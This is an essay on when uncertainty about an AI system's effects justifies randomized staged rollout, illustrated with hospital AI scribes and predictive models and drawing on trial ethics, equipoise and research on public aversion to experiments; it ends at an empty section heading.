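# When Uncertainty About an AI System's Effects Justifies Randomized Staged Deployment

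## Ways to release an AI system whose effects are uncertain

Randomized staged deployment means releasing a system in steps and choosing at random who gets it first, so that an organisation can compare people who have it with people who do not have it yet. The method comes from clinical trials and from the experiments that internet companies run on their websites. It matters for AI because organisations often put AI systems into use before anyone knows whether they help. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the report of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025) write that AI tools can have important effects on health, good or bad, which often nobody has quantified because evaluation is very hard or no rule requires it. Medical Brief quoted Angus as saying, on a point raised at the meeting, that the most adopted tools have been the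 least evaluated.

A hypothetical hospital group runs twenty clinics with 400 doctors. A vendor offers it an AI scribe, an assistant that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. The scribe may save each doctor several hours a week. It may also leave an allergy out of a note, and a tired doctor may sign the note without noticing. The managers have watched a demonstration and read the vendor's figures, but they do not know the net effect on their own doctors and patients. They have four options: withhold the scribe, release it to everyone, release it first to users they choose, or release it first to users selected at random.

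### Withholding, and deployment on judgment

One option is to withhold the system. In *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, Bruce (2026) reported on hospital technology chiefs who named AI uses that they still refuse to put into service. In the invented case, withholding the assistant protects patients from its errors but denies them whatever good it would do. The managers would also learn little. They could run the assistant in shadow mode, on live cases with the output hidden from anyone who acts on the case, but this would show them only how accurate the drafts are, not what doctors do with them. They could also wait for results from other hospitals, but those results may not apply to their own, since, as Angus and colleagues stress, a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, the training of its users and the setting.

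At the other extreme is deployment on judgment, in which managers release the assistant to everyone because they believe it works, and keep no comparison group. Sometimes nobody makes a central decision. According to *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, a 2026 survey, about 40% of British general practitioners use AI scribes, and most adoption has spread by suggestion among peers. If the assistant is good, deploying it this way benefits everyone soonest, but it also makes it hard to find out whether the assistant is good.

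Asking users how an AI system has affected their work can give the wrong answer. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews several studies in which users misjudged the effect. In a study of 252 physicians, 86.5% felt that an AI scribe had cut their documentation time, but they were no more likely than the others to have had a measured reduction. In a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Their tasks took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards they still believed that they had saved time. The trial used tools from early 2025, and METR (2026) has since written that programmers probably do work faster with newer ones. Users can also underestimate the benefit. In another experiment that Lobentanzer describes, programmers finished a simple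 standard task 56% faster with AI but estimated their gain at about 35%.

A more careful manager would measure note-writing time before and after the release. Pelletier, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe*, did this at Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio and found that 84 clinicians spent 2.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment once they had the scribe. But other things change in a hospital over the same months, such as staffing, templates and the mix of patients, and any of them can shorten notes. Pelletier and colleagues acknowledged this problem and modelled the trend from before the scribe arrived. Such a model can only estimate how long notes would have taken without the scribe. A control group of people who work without the new system over the same period would show this directly, but releasing the system to everyone leaves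 no such group.

### Releasing first to chosen users

Most cautious organisations release a system in stages, beginning with people they have picked. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that AI developers first give access to a small, selected set of deployers, watch for problems while the system is still easy to update or withdraw, and then widen access. Software companies call a similar practice phased release. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) cites Apple's App Store, which lets developers spread an update over seven days, and notes that phased release makes users wait longer for updates that turn out to be good. For generative models, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work that places release on a gradient from fully closed, through staged and hosted access, to fully open.

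Stages of this kind are good at catching large faults. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes how UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's hospital system, tried out an AI scribe before beginning a randomized trial of it. After a change to the note template, the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35%, a drop large enough to notice without a control group. Accuracy recovered after the staff redesigned the template and trained the users. Early users also tend to give more feedback. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with 28 physicians at a European university hospital, followed by a release that 1,028 people took up. The volume of feedback fell after the pilot.

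Chosen users are a much poorer guide to the size of an effect, because they differ from the people who come later. Akron Children's first offered its scribe to whole departments and then gave the unclaimed licences to volunteers. Of the 14 volunteers, 13 adopted it, compared with 34 of the 51 other clinicians (whom Pelletier and colleagues call "randomly assigned", although their methods describe no lottery). These numbers are small, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But adopters also differed from refusers in ways that bear on the result. They had more clinic days and were further behind on paperwork, closing a median of 79% of their charts on the same day, compared with 94% for refusers. The hospital then expanded the pilot by recruiting more volunteers, so the saving of 2.8 minutes applies to clinicians who wanted a scribe.

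A pilot with volunteers can greatly overstate the average time that an assistant saves. Suppose that 100 of the 400 doctors in the hypothetical hospital group are slow at notes and would save ten minutes a day with the assistant, while the other 300 are quick and would lose two minutes a day checking its drafts. If all the volunteers are slow at notes, the pilot shows an average saving of ten minutes a day, but release to everyone would save an average of (100 × 10 − 300 × 2) ÷ 400, or one minute. In the evidence that Lobentanzer reviews, savings from scribes were likewise concentrated among doctors who had already been inefficient at documentation.

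Good statistics reduce the problem with comparing volunteers to non-volunteers but do not remove it. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a 2026 study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, compared 1,809 clinicians who received AI scribes at five American academic health systems with 6,772 who did not. At four of the five, clinicians had opted in. The study compared changes over time instead of levels, which cancels any fixed difference between the groups but not a difference that appears at the moment of adoption, as when a doctor signs up for the scribe in the same month that she resolves to stop writing long notes. It found that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, but Rotenstein and colleagues say that causes they did not observe may explain the result.

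Results from early sites can mislead in the same way as results from early volunteers. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* examines an American energy-saving programme that ran 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the effect in the next 101, because utilities in environmentally minded areas had joined first and their customers responded more. Randomizing households within each site did not prevent this bias, since the sites themselves were not chosen at random. This is a reason for the hospital group to randomize across all twenty clinics, not only within the one whose director is keen.

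### Letting chance decide the order

Suppose the managers draw lots. The doctors whose names are drawn get the assistant now, the rest form the control group, and the later stages follow when the comparison is done. Any difference between the two groups is then the effect of the assistant on the doctors who have it, plus whatever difference would have existed anyway. That second difference is unknown when doctors volunteer, but random assignment makes it zero on average, even for traits the managers never thought to measure. With enough doctors, the remaining chance difference is small and can be calculated. In the example above, a random eighty doctors would include about twenty slow ones and sixty quick ones, and the first stage would show a saving of about one minute.

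In a trial published as *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to a control group that carried on as usual. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, and the other made no significant difference. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah, the health system planned the comparison ahead of a system-wide rollout of the tool it selected. Rethinking Clinical Trials describes a 24-week study at UW Health that randomly assigned the order in which 66 clinicians got access to an AI scribe, so those in the control group got it later.

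Both were pragmatic trials. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* traces the label to 1967, when Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished pragmatic trials, which test whether a treatment does work in routine practice, from trials that test whether it can work under controlled conditions. In the Los Angeles trial, for example, physicians used their assigned scribes in only about a third of visits, and the results included the other visits too. The trial therefore measured the effect of making a scribe available, which is usually what an organisation deciding on a release needs to know.

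Companies use the term "A/B test" for a randomized comparison of two versions of a product or practice, usually run on their own users. *A/B Testing Gets an Upgrade for the Digital Age* (Gilbert, 2024) describes it as another name for a simple randomized trial and says that each of the largest technology firms reportedly runs more than 10,000 a year. When a company builds such tests into a phased release, the industry calls it a controlled rollout, which is the same thing as randomized staged deployment.

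Randomizing individuals fails when treating one person changes things for another. Gilbert gives the example of a ride-hailing firm that offers some drivers higher tips. Those drivers spend longer on the road and take passengers from the rest, so comparing the two sets of drivers no longer shows what would happen if every driver got the tips. In the hospital group, doctors in the same clinic share patients and read each other's notes, so a doctor without the assistant still works from notes that it drafted. Cluster randomization addresses this by assigning whole clinics, rather than individual doctors, to have the system or not. But it gives the managers less information, because they have only twenty units to compare instead of 400, and chance can put most of the busy clinics on one side of the comparison.

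Random assignment also doesn't correct for bias in who enters a trial. When METR repeated its study of programmers with newer tools, some declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. The measured gains were modest and statistically uncertain, and METR thinks they probably understate the true effect. Enthusiasts are more likely to join a volunteer pilot, which tends to make the tool look better than it is, but they may avoid a trial that could take the tool away. An organisation that controls access can avoid both distortions by randomly assigning everyone, if it is entitled to do so without asking each person.

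### Better notes and healthier patients

All the clinical results so far concern the process of writing notes, not what happens to patients afterwards. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a nearly identical example, a trial in which AI summaries reduce documentation time. Such a trial shows that the summaries save time, but not whether they preserve clinical meaning or whether later care is safe. Answering those questions requires counting the omissions and distortions that matter and following the patients.

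Trials measure processes because doing so is quick and cheap. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that health projects sometimes record whether people engage with a messaging service because it is harder to trace how that engagement affects their health. In the hospital group, every visit produces a time-stamped note, whereas a missed allergy may hurt one patient in many thousands, months later, in a different building. *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, UCLA Health's announcement of the university's own trial, calls for longer studies of the quality, costs and experience of care. Improving a process can be worthwhile in itself, for example when it frees doctors' evenings, but a hospital that adopts the assistant to save time still needs evidence that patients are not worse off as a result.

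### Permission, duty and who bears it

The hospital group could learn more by drawing lots to decide which doctors, and through them which patients, get the assistant first. Whether it should do so depends partly on whether the managers are permitted to randomize. The usual answer depends on equipoise, the kind of uncertainty about which option is better that is held to make random assignment acceptable. It also depends on whether the patients must consent or an ethics committee may waive consent, so that they can be included without each being asked.

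A deployer that is permitted to randomize a release is not necessarily required to. A company unsure which of two button colours to use may run an A/B test, but it wrongs nobody if it picks one by taste. An assistant that shapes medical records is a harder case. One could argue that a hospital fails its patients if it releases the assistant to everyone when it is uncertain of the effect and has the means to check. Anyone who argues that deployers must randomize has to show first that they are permitted to, since a duty to randomize implies permission.

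Angus and colleagues report considerable debate about who is responsible for evaluating AI tools in health care. The developer knows the system best, sells it to many hospitals and could spread the cost of a trial across all of them. But a trial supports conclusions only about the combination of model, clinicians and workflow it tested, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* observes of AI-assisted diagnosis, so the developer's trial in one hospital only partly shows how the system will perform in the next. The organisation that uses the system has the patients, the records and the power to decide which clinic gets it first, but it may be too small to run a useful trial. A group with 400 doctors can run a useful comparison by itself, while a practice with three would detect only a large fault. For a practice that small, any duty to compare would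 have to fall on the developer or on many practices acting together.

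## The argument that deployers have a duty to run comparisons

If the hospital group gives an untested scribe to all 400 of its doctors, every patient receives care that relies on notes whose errors nobody has counted, and no patient has agreed to this. The argument for a duty to compare starts from that exposure:

1. An organisation that releases an untested system to everyone exposes everyone to effects that nobody knows.
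2. If it first releases the system to a randomly chosen part, it exposes fewer people to those effects, and it gives nobody anything that it could not permissibly have given to all.
3. The comparison shows whether the system helps or harms, which a release to everyone leaves unclear.
4. An organisation that acts on people has reason to find out what its actions do to them, if it can do so at reasonable cost.
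5. An organisation that may release a system to everyone therefore has reason to compare first. When much is at stake and the comparison is cheap, that reason amounts to a duty.

Suppose that in one note in 5,000, the scribe omits an allergy the doctor would have recorded, and that each doctor writes 1,000 notes in three months. Releasing the scribe to all 400 doctors would then cause 80 omissions in that time. A first stage of 80 randomly chosen doctors would cause 16, and the notes of the other 320 would show how many allergies doctors omit without the scribe.

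The conclusion depends on the managers having the right to give the scribe to all 400 doctors. If they lack that right, the argument does not show that they may give it to 80.

It is also not obvious that a comparison gives nobody anything impermissible, because an option can be acceptable if everyone gets it but not if only half do. An employer may raise all salaries or none, but employees can fairly complain if it raises half of them by lot. Whether a choice is permissible can also depend on the reason for it. A doctor may prescribe whichever of two drugs she judges better for her patient, but it doesn't follow that she may choose by tossing a coin. The argument works best where someone would otherwise pick one option for everybody on a hunch, because randomizing then doesn't replace any judgment about individuals. Most software releases are like this, including the hospital's, where managers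 were never going to decide patient by patient who should have the scribe.

### From Smithells's complaint to the A/B illusion

The contrast between half and all comes from medicine, where the paediatrician Richard Smithells complained that he needed permission to give a drug to half of his patients, "but not to give it to them all". *Research ethics committees*, a 2005 paper, quotes him while discussing the Finnish rules. It points out that a less knowledgeable doctor may prescribe the same drug in ordinary care without the consent procedures that a trial requires, and warns that the extra requirements may tempt doctors to keep introducing new treatments unsystematically.

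*Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a 1976 paper on trial methods, asserts an "ethical imperative" to discover how to treat patients most effectively. It also describes a paradox. Any trial that gives good evidence for one treatment would have given almost as good evidence if the last patient on the worse treatment had received the better one. A doctor who has noticed the trend therefore cannot justify giving that patient the worse treatment. The same reasoning applies to the patient before, and to the one before that, until no trial can reach a clear answer. Doctors who reason this way end up harming the patients they mean to protect. The paper recommends not showing physicians the interim results.

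Smithells's own research later showed the burden such an imperative can place on a control group. His results suggested that vitamins taken before conception prevent certain birth defects, and Britain's Medical Research Council wanted a placebo-controlled trial to settle the matter. According to *Making birth defects 'preventable'*, a history of the dispute, epidemiologists defended the trial as a "social responsibility", while many clinicians refused to give women a placebo when doctors already widely recommended vitamins. The organisers argued that participants would accept the risk of an abortion for the sake of certainty. The duty to learn conflicted with the duty to the individual patient because one option already looked better.

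The philosopher Alex John London has argued that a duty of care brings with it a duty to learn. Someone who must act in a patient's interest has to know what serves that interest, and when nobody knows, finding out is part of caring well. This argument fits hospitals, but a company that offers a chatbot or a news feed owes its users a less definite duty of care, so a case for comparison outside medicine needs a different basis.

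The bioethicist and lawyer Michelle Meyer argued from consistency instead in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), written after the public anger over a Facebook experiment on the emotional content of users' feeds. She coined the term "A/B illusion" for what she calls a moral-cognitive mistake: finding it more suspicious to randomize people between two practices than to impose one of them, untested, on everyone. Her example in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* is an employer who wonders whether staff would save more for retirement if the yearly letter about the savings plan told them what colleagues of a similar age save. The employer could send everyone the new letter or send everyone the old one, on a hunch or for no reason at all. If both choices are acceptable, Meyer argues, nobody should be outraged when the employer sends each letter to half the staff to learn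 which one helps.

If Meyer is right about the illusion, a comparison is no worse than a uniform release, but that doesn't establish a duty to run one. Meyer goes further for companies that already have inconclusive evidence of harm, arguing that those that ignore it and don't try to find out the truth shirk their responsibility and exploit their users. In a 2019 lecture, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, she extended the point to health systems, schools, businesses and governments, which "often have an ethical obligation to experiment" because they control the means of randomization.

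Meyer limits the claim to low-risk experiments. They must also aim to learn how a practice affects the people subject to it, and those people must stand to benefit from the answer. This requirement excludes the cases the legal scholar Ryan Calo had objected to, in which firms experiment to extract more money from customers. For example, Meyer's argument does not support a company that randomizes users between two chatbot personalities to see which one sells more subscriptions. Meyer also wants people with no stake in the study to review it beforehand, and she favours telling the subjects afterwards. If the company ignores an important result, she thinks it may have to publish the result so that users can decide for themselves.

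### Predictive models and the moving target

Leuchter, Turner and Ouyang proposed in *NEJM AI* in 2025 that short-term randomized deployment be the default for predictive models. In a hospital, a predictive model estimates a patient's risk of an event such as an emergency readmission, and staff act on the estimate. Under a randomized default, staff would see the scores of only a randomly selected group of patients for a limited period, and the hospital would then keep, change or drop the model. A hospital would have to justify skipping the comparison, rather than justify running it as it does now.

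The case for the proposal rests on a "moving target" problem, in which two things can change while a hospital tries to measure a model's effects.

A before-and-after study can mislead when the background rate of the event changes. Suppose a hospital discharges 2,000 high-risk patients a year, of whom 400, or 20%, return as emergencies. It then installs a model, and nurses telephone each patient the model flags. The next year 320 of 2,000 return, or 16%, and the managers credit the model with preventing 80 readmissions. But a new outpatient clinic has opened nearby, and without the model only 12% would have returned, because the phone calls replaced home visits that did more good. The model therefore raised the readmission rate by four percentage points, though the before-and-after study shows a four-point reduction. If the hospital had shown nurses the scores of a randomly chosen half of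 the patients, it would have seen 160 readmissions among those 1,000 and 120 among the other 1,000. The clinic would have affected both groups equally, so it would not have distorted the difference between them.

The outcome the model predicts also changes, because staff act on the prediction. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without extra help, and the help prevents half of those readmissions. Only 20 of the 100 now return, so the model's hit rate falls from 40% to 20%, and a manager who monitors accuracy may retire a model that is working well. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can also look accurate after deployment, by the standard measures, while making patients worse off. They describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a model's use makes its own predictions come true. If a model forecasts that a patient will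 die and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the forecast counts as correct when the patient dies.

Randomized deployment addresses both problems. The hospital can run the model in shadow mode on the control patients and compare its predictions with their outcomes, which shows how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them. The difference in outcomes between the two groups shows whether acting on the predictions helps.

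Few deployers run these comparisons. *Clinical deployment environments*, which argues that machine learning in health should meet the same standard of randomization as drugs, reports that 358 of the 350,000 studies on the American trial registry in 2020 evaluated such systems, and only 66 of those were randomized. Randomized trials of language models are also rare. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites a count of 1,048 studies of language models in real clinical use between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 (under 2%) were prospective randomized trials.

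### What people think of experiments

One possible reason for the shortage is that people dislike experiments. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about one decision and rated how appropriate it was on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist that prevents deadly infections from catheters. Some participants read that the director prints the checklist on all the doctors' badges, others that the director hangs it as a poster in every treatment room, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one or the other. The average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

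Psychologists express such gaps in standard deviations (*d*) and by convention treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The experiment scored 0.94 lower than the badges and 1.32 lower than the posters. Later studies mostly found smaller gaps. Outside medicine, Meyer and colleagues found an average gap of 0.44 across six domains, including genetic testing, pensions and autonomous vehicle design, and no significant gap in a seventh, basic income. Among healthcare providers at Geisinger, an American health system, the gap was about 0.86, similar to the gap among laypeople. Education and scientific literacy explained almost none of the variation.

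Participants' comments suggest some of the reasons. In the four experiments whose comments the team coded, 18% of those who rated a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the people involved. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a uniform policy, although the policy involved no more consent. Another 24% objected to experimenting itself, using phrases like "guinea pigs". Few objected to randomness itself. In one scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic already received one of two blood pressure drugs depending on which doctor was free. The trial still scored 0.64 below the policies, although a repeat on another survey platform found a gap of only 0.15.

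Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion in their research on corporate experiments: people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. In *Experimentation Aversion*, a commentary on the dispute, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) explain how the averages can mislead. If 30% of people cannot eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30% cannot eat one with peanuts, 60% will object to a random draw between the two, though none of them minds experiments. The right test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the option they like less. Meyer and colleagues had shown each participant only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the missing ratings by pairing participants. In the seven non-medical scenarios, the aversion vanished, with an average rating of 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the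 worse option.

They also criticised the two medical scenarios, where aversion remained after the correction. Readers of the experiment, unlike readers of the badge policy, learn that the hospital director has two ways of preventing deaths and withholds one from each patient. The doctor who tests two drugs reveals that he is unsure how to treat his patients, and he may be breaking the law by running a trial without oversight.

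Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical point by showing all three decisions to the same people. Their five studies, with 1,955 participants, applied the stricter test of whether people rated the experiment below their own less-preferred policy. In four scenarios participants did, by 0.24 to 0.39 standard deviations. In the fifth, about autonomous vehicles, they rated the experiment higher by 0.25 standard deviations. Across all five, 44% ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best, so opinion was more divided than hostile. This is better evidence than the 2019 averages, and it supports a real but modest aversion in some settings. The design also meets part of the complaint about hidden information, since every participant knew both options, though a doctor who runs a trial still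 looks less sure of himself than one who prescribes a treatment.

Clinicians' views matter more than the public's here because clinicians can stop a trial. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 laypeople during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. By the stricter test, clinicians were averse to trials of masking rules (0.74), two corticosteroid drugs (0.49) and checklists (0.30). They were not averse to a trial of two vaccines, and 58% of them ranked that trial as the best choice. Laypeople showed no aversion to the corticosteroid trial. Across all scenarios and both groups, 28% to 57% of respondents rated the experiment below both alternatives, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. The average rating of an experiment was usually close to neutral. The clinicians all came from Geisinger and only 15% were doctors,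 so the figures are a poor guide to what most physicians think.

Researchers dispute whether the effect generalizes. Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies in several Western countries. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that they found aversion when they copied an original study exactly, but no general aversion in the six studies where they changed the wording, the participants or the questions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the six studies changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of the measures did show aversion. Long descriptions and six questions per hospital may also have tired the respondents. Mazar's team continued the argument in PNAS in May 2024 with *Reply to Vogt et al: What does it mean that a phenomenon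 generalizes?* The two camps' results would be compatible if aversion recurs across different groups of people, as Vogt and colleagues stress, but depends on how researchers put the question. Vogt and colleagues report that aversion shrinks, without disappearing, when the scenario specifies that participants consented. They also note that studies asking people how likely they were to choose a hospital that runs trials found neither aversion nor its opposite.

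These surveys all asked about imaginary cases, but Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, gave people a real decision. A German programme helps low-income households to replace old refrigerators, and its managers could encourage them with a reworded letter or with a reminder fixed inside the appliance. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39% of participants chose a randomized comparison over giving everyone the letter or everyone the reminder. A separate group of 500 then voted on what would happen to 200 real households, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly drawn vote, and 72% voted for the comparison. Among 75 welfare officials and practitioners, 67% also voted for it. The voters could earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want the information, but raising their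 chance of doing so from 10% to 90% did not significantly change how they voted.

Whether deployers have a duty to compare does not depend on public approval, but disapproval does affect what they do. Meyer and colleagues observe that leaders who expect objections may skip the comparison or run it in secret. The study by Chlond and colleagues suggests that such leaders overestimate the resistance, at least when the programme is low-stakes and the benefit of learning is obvious. An AI rollout also differs from most of the survey scenarios, which compare two new measures. The hospital group would compare the scribe with ordinary practice, so the control group would lose nothing it has now.

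### What a comparison costs

A comparison takes staff time and delays a good system for the people in the control group. Meyer concedes that testing every change this way would bring the world to a standstill. She adds that makers of digital products have a heavier duty to test because they can do it unusually quickly and cheaply. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* makes a similar case for hospitals, where much of the data collection can be automatic if electronic records already capture outcomes such as length of stay or readmission.

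A rough calculation shows when delay is worthwhile. Suppose the hospital managers think there is an 80% chance that the scribe does one unit of good per doctor per month and a 20% chance that it does two units of harm. Its expected benefit is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units per doctor per month. The managers can release it to all 400 doctors and never learn whether it helps or harms, or they can give it to a random half, find out, and then release it to everyone or withdraw it.

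| Useful life of the scribe | Release to all | Six-month comparison first | One-month comparison first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 5,760 | 10,080 | 11,280 |
| 9 months | 1,440 | 1,440 | 2,640 |

A six-month comparison nearly doubles the scribe's expected value if the scribe will stay in use for three years, but adds nothing if a new version replaces it after nine months. These figures overstate the value of comparison because they assume that it always gives the right answer, which one month of data may not. They also depend on how confident the managers are in the scribe. If they are 99% sure that it is good, releasing it to everyone has the higher expected value even over three years, at 13,968 units compared with 13,044 for the six-month comparison.

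The nine-month row shows the problem that Fosset, Pensier and colleagues raise in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, where they argue that conventional randomized trials suit AI badly. A trial typically takes a year or more, they write, and developers may have replaced the model by then. They give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. International guidelines changed the definition of sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. The researchers conclude that a trial spanning such a change would face "catastrophic confounding".

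That conclusion is too strong. A new definition reaches patients with and without the model at the same time, so the comparison between them stays fair in each period, although its meaning changes halfway through. The change would have distorted a before-and-after study spanning 2016 much more. The worry about speed is sound, but it counts against long trials, and Leuchter, Turner and Ouyang propose short ones. The scribe trial at UW Health took 24 weeks.

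Deployers can sometimes measure a system's effects without randomizing. If nurses call every patient whose risk score exceeds 50, patients who score 51 and 49 are nearly alike except for the call, so the gap in their outcomes estimates its effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk* (2025) rates this method, regression discontinuity, as nearly as reliable as a randomized trial if the threshold strictly determines treatment. But it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold. In its usual form, it also fails when a model keeps learning from earlier patients, because one patient's treatment then influences the next patient's score. A deployer with a fixed model and a strict cut-off could use this method to meet much of a duty to learn, but it doesn't work for an AI scribe, which has no score or cut-off.

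### Stricter rules for untested releases

Someone who accepts that deployers treat experiments and untested releases inconsistently could fix this by changing the treatment of either one. Meyer would have people worry less about low-risk experiments, but a critic may prefer that they worry more about untested releases and require both to have the review and consent that researchers now need.

Meyer accepts this as a "third option" beside testing and releasing untested, for two reasons. First, some practices are wrong whatever their effects. If a company tuned its news feed to swing an election, the right response would be to stop it, not to measure how well it worked. Second, some innovations are likely enough to cause serious harm that their makers should have to test them on small groups before general release, as drug makers have had to since thalidomide.

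The second reason has force for AI systems. A scribe that can alter a medical record, or a model that decides which patients a nurse calls, may belong in that category. If so, the argument starts from a false premise, because managers never had permission to release the system to everyone. Stricter rules would still not eliminate experiments. As Meyer points out, somebody has to go first in a pre-release trial too, and small trials of selected people miss harms that are slow, subtle or peculiar to ordinary use. The critic and Meyer therefore both accept comparisons but disagree about the safeguards, especially whether patients or users must agree to take part. A deployer who cites the A/B illusion to avoid outside review ignores Meyer's support for such review.

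### Experts who should already know

Another reply is that people in charge are supposed to know what works, so a director who draws lots admits to not doing the job. In the 2019 surveys, 9.5% of the participants whose comments the team coded said something like this, usually to explain why an untested policy was fine. Chlond and colleagues likewise found that people supported an experiment less when they believed more was already known about the policy.

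The reply is correct when the experts do know. If three good trials in similar hospitals had shown that the scribe harms patients, a lottery would be the wrong way to decide who gets it. But confidence is weak evidence of knowledge. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* quotes Meyer on the qualities that get people to the top of a company or hospital: "magically knowing in advance what does and doesn't work is not one of them". Pearson Education, a publisher, once randomized schools to use its mathematics and computer science software with or without encouragement for students as they worked. Students without the encouragement attempted more problems. As Meyer and colleagues note, the company might well have acted on intuition and given everyone the worse version. The programmers in METR's trial, described earlier, misjudged even the direction of an effect on their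 own work.

### Learning by experiment in a changing organisation

The duty to compare also assumes that deployers can learn something useful from a comparison, but in a complicated organisation they may learn less than they think. If 80 of the 400 doctors save an hour a day, the managers leave the appointment schedule alone and the doctors go home earlier. If all 400 save an hour, the managers may add appointments. The first stage would then have measured a benefit that disappears with full release, and adding more doctors to that stage would not reveal this. Randomizing whole clinics helps if each clinic sets its own schedule, but not if the group's head office sets them all.

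Even a sound result holds only for a while. *Clinical deployment environments* argues that no one can ever declare an algorithm permanently effective, so institutions that rely on such tools need to run their own continuous evaluations. This makes the duty more demanding, because no single trial can fulfill it. It also makes each comparison less valuable, because the results help fewer people and become outdated sooner. A hospital with 400 doctors and good electronic records can still justify repeated short comparisons. If a tool's main effects appear only once everyone has it, a small first stage limits how many people are exposed at the start but cannot provide the knowledge that was supposed to justify making the others wait.

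## How much uncertainty a randomized rollout requires

Hospital managers who are 99% sure that an AI scribe is good may do better to release it to everyone, but those who are only 80% sure may still gain from running a randomized comparison first. Medical ethicists have traditionally asked for more doubt than that. Their test is equipoise, and *Evidence-based uncertainty*, a short guide to the idea, still presents it as the only condition under which randomization is defensible. On the strictest version of the test, a doctor who thinks one treatment is even slightly more likely to be better may not assign patients to treatments at random.

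### From one doctor's doubt to the profession's

The legal scholar Charles Fried introduced equipoise into research ethics in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. A doctor owes each patient a personal judgment about what is best for him, but a randomized trial assigns his treatment by chance. Under Fried's rule, as *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) states it, a doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial only if she is genuinely uncertain which treatment to prefer. If she has no preference, random assignment deprives the patient of nothing her judgment would have given him.

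Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that hardly any trial could satisfy this rule from start to finish. The early results that make a new treatment worth testing also give the doctor a reason to prefer it. Once the trial is running, she also faces the paradox of the last patient, described in the 1976 paper on trial methods. Freedman rejected that paper's remedy of keeping interim results from doctors. He wrote that a doctor has to seek out information that bears on her patient's treatment, and that agreeing not to look is as wrong as failing to call the laboratory for a test result.

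Freedman called an exact balance of evidence "theoretical equipoise" and proposed clinical equipoise in its place. Clinical equipoise exists when experts disagree, or soon will, about which treatment is preferable. A trial is ethical if this disagreement exists at the start and a successful result is likely to settle it. The investigator may favour treatment B, and may even want it for her own family, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues favour A. Freedman's reason was that the profession as a whole decides what counts as good medicine, so a hunch that would not convince a doctor's colleagues should not determine how she treats her patients. It is largely luck whether a patient meets a doctor who prefers B or an equally competent one who prefers A. A doctor with a strong preference may have to disclose it to the patient, who is free to refuse the trial.

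The new rule leaves open how many experts must disagree. On Freedman's account, equipoise ends when no open-minded clinician who knew the results would still favour A. Taken literally, this means one dissenter in a hundred could keep a trial going. *What do we talk about when we talk about "equipoise"?* (Dewar, Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) reports seven definitions collected from 15 stroke researchers, 15 chairs of research ethics boards and 15 philosophers. Only 14 people, 11 of them philosophers, gave Freedman's. Some proposed checking for equipoise by surveying colleagues or by a vote of the ethics board, but none said how much disagreement would be enough. Most of the people invited did not take part, so the proportions are weak evidence of how common each definition is. The confusion is still a practical problem, because an ethics board learns very little from a deployer's claim that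 "there is equipoise" until she explains whose doubt she means and what it is about.

### Whether a trial is a form of care

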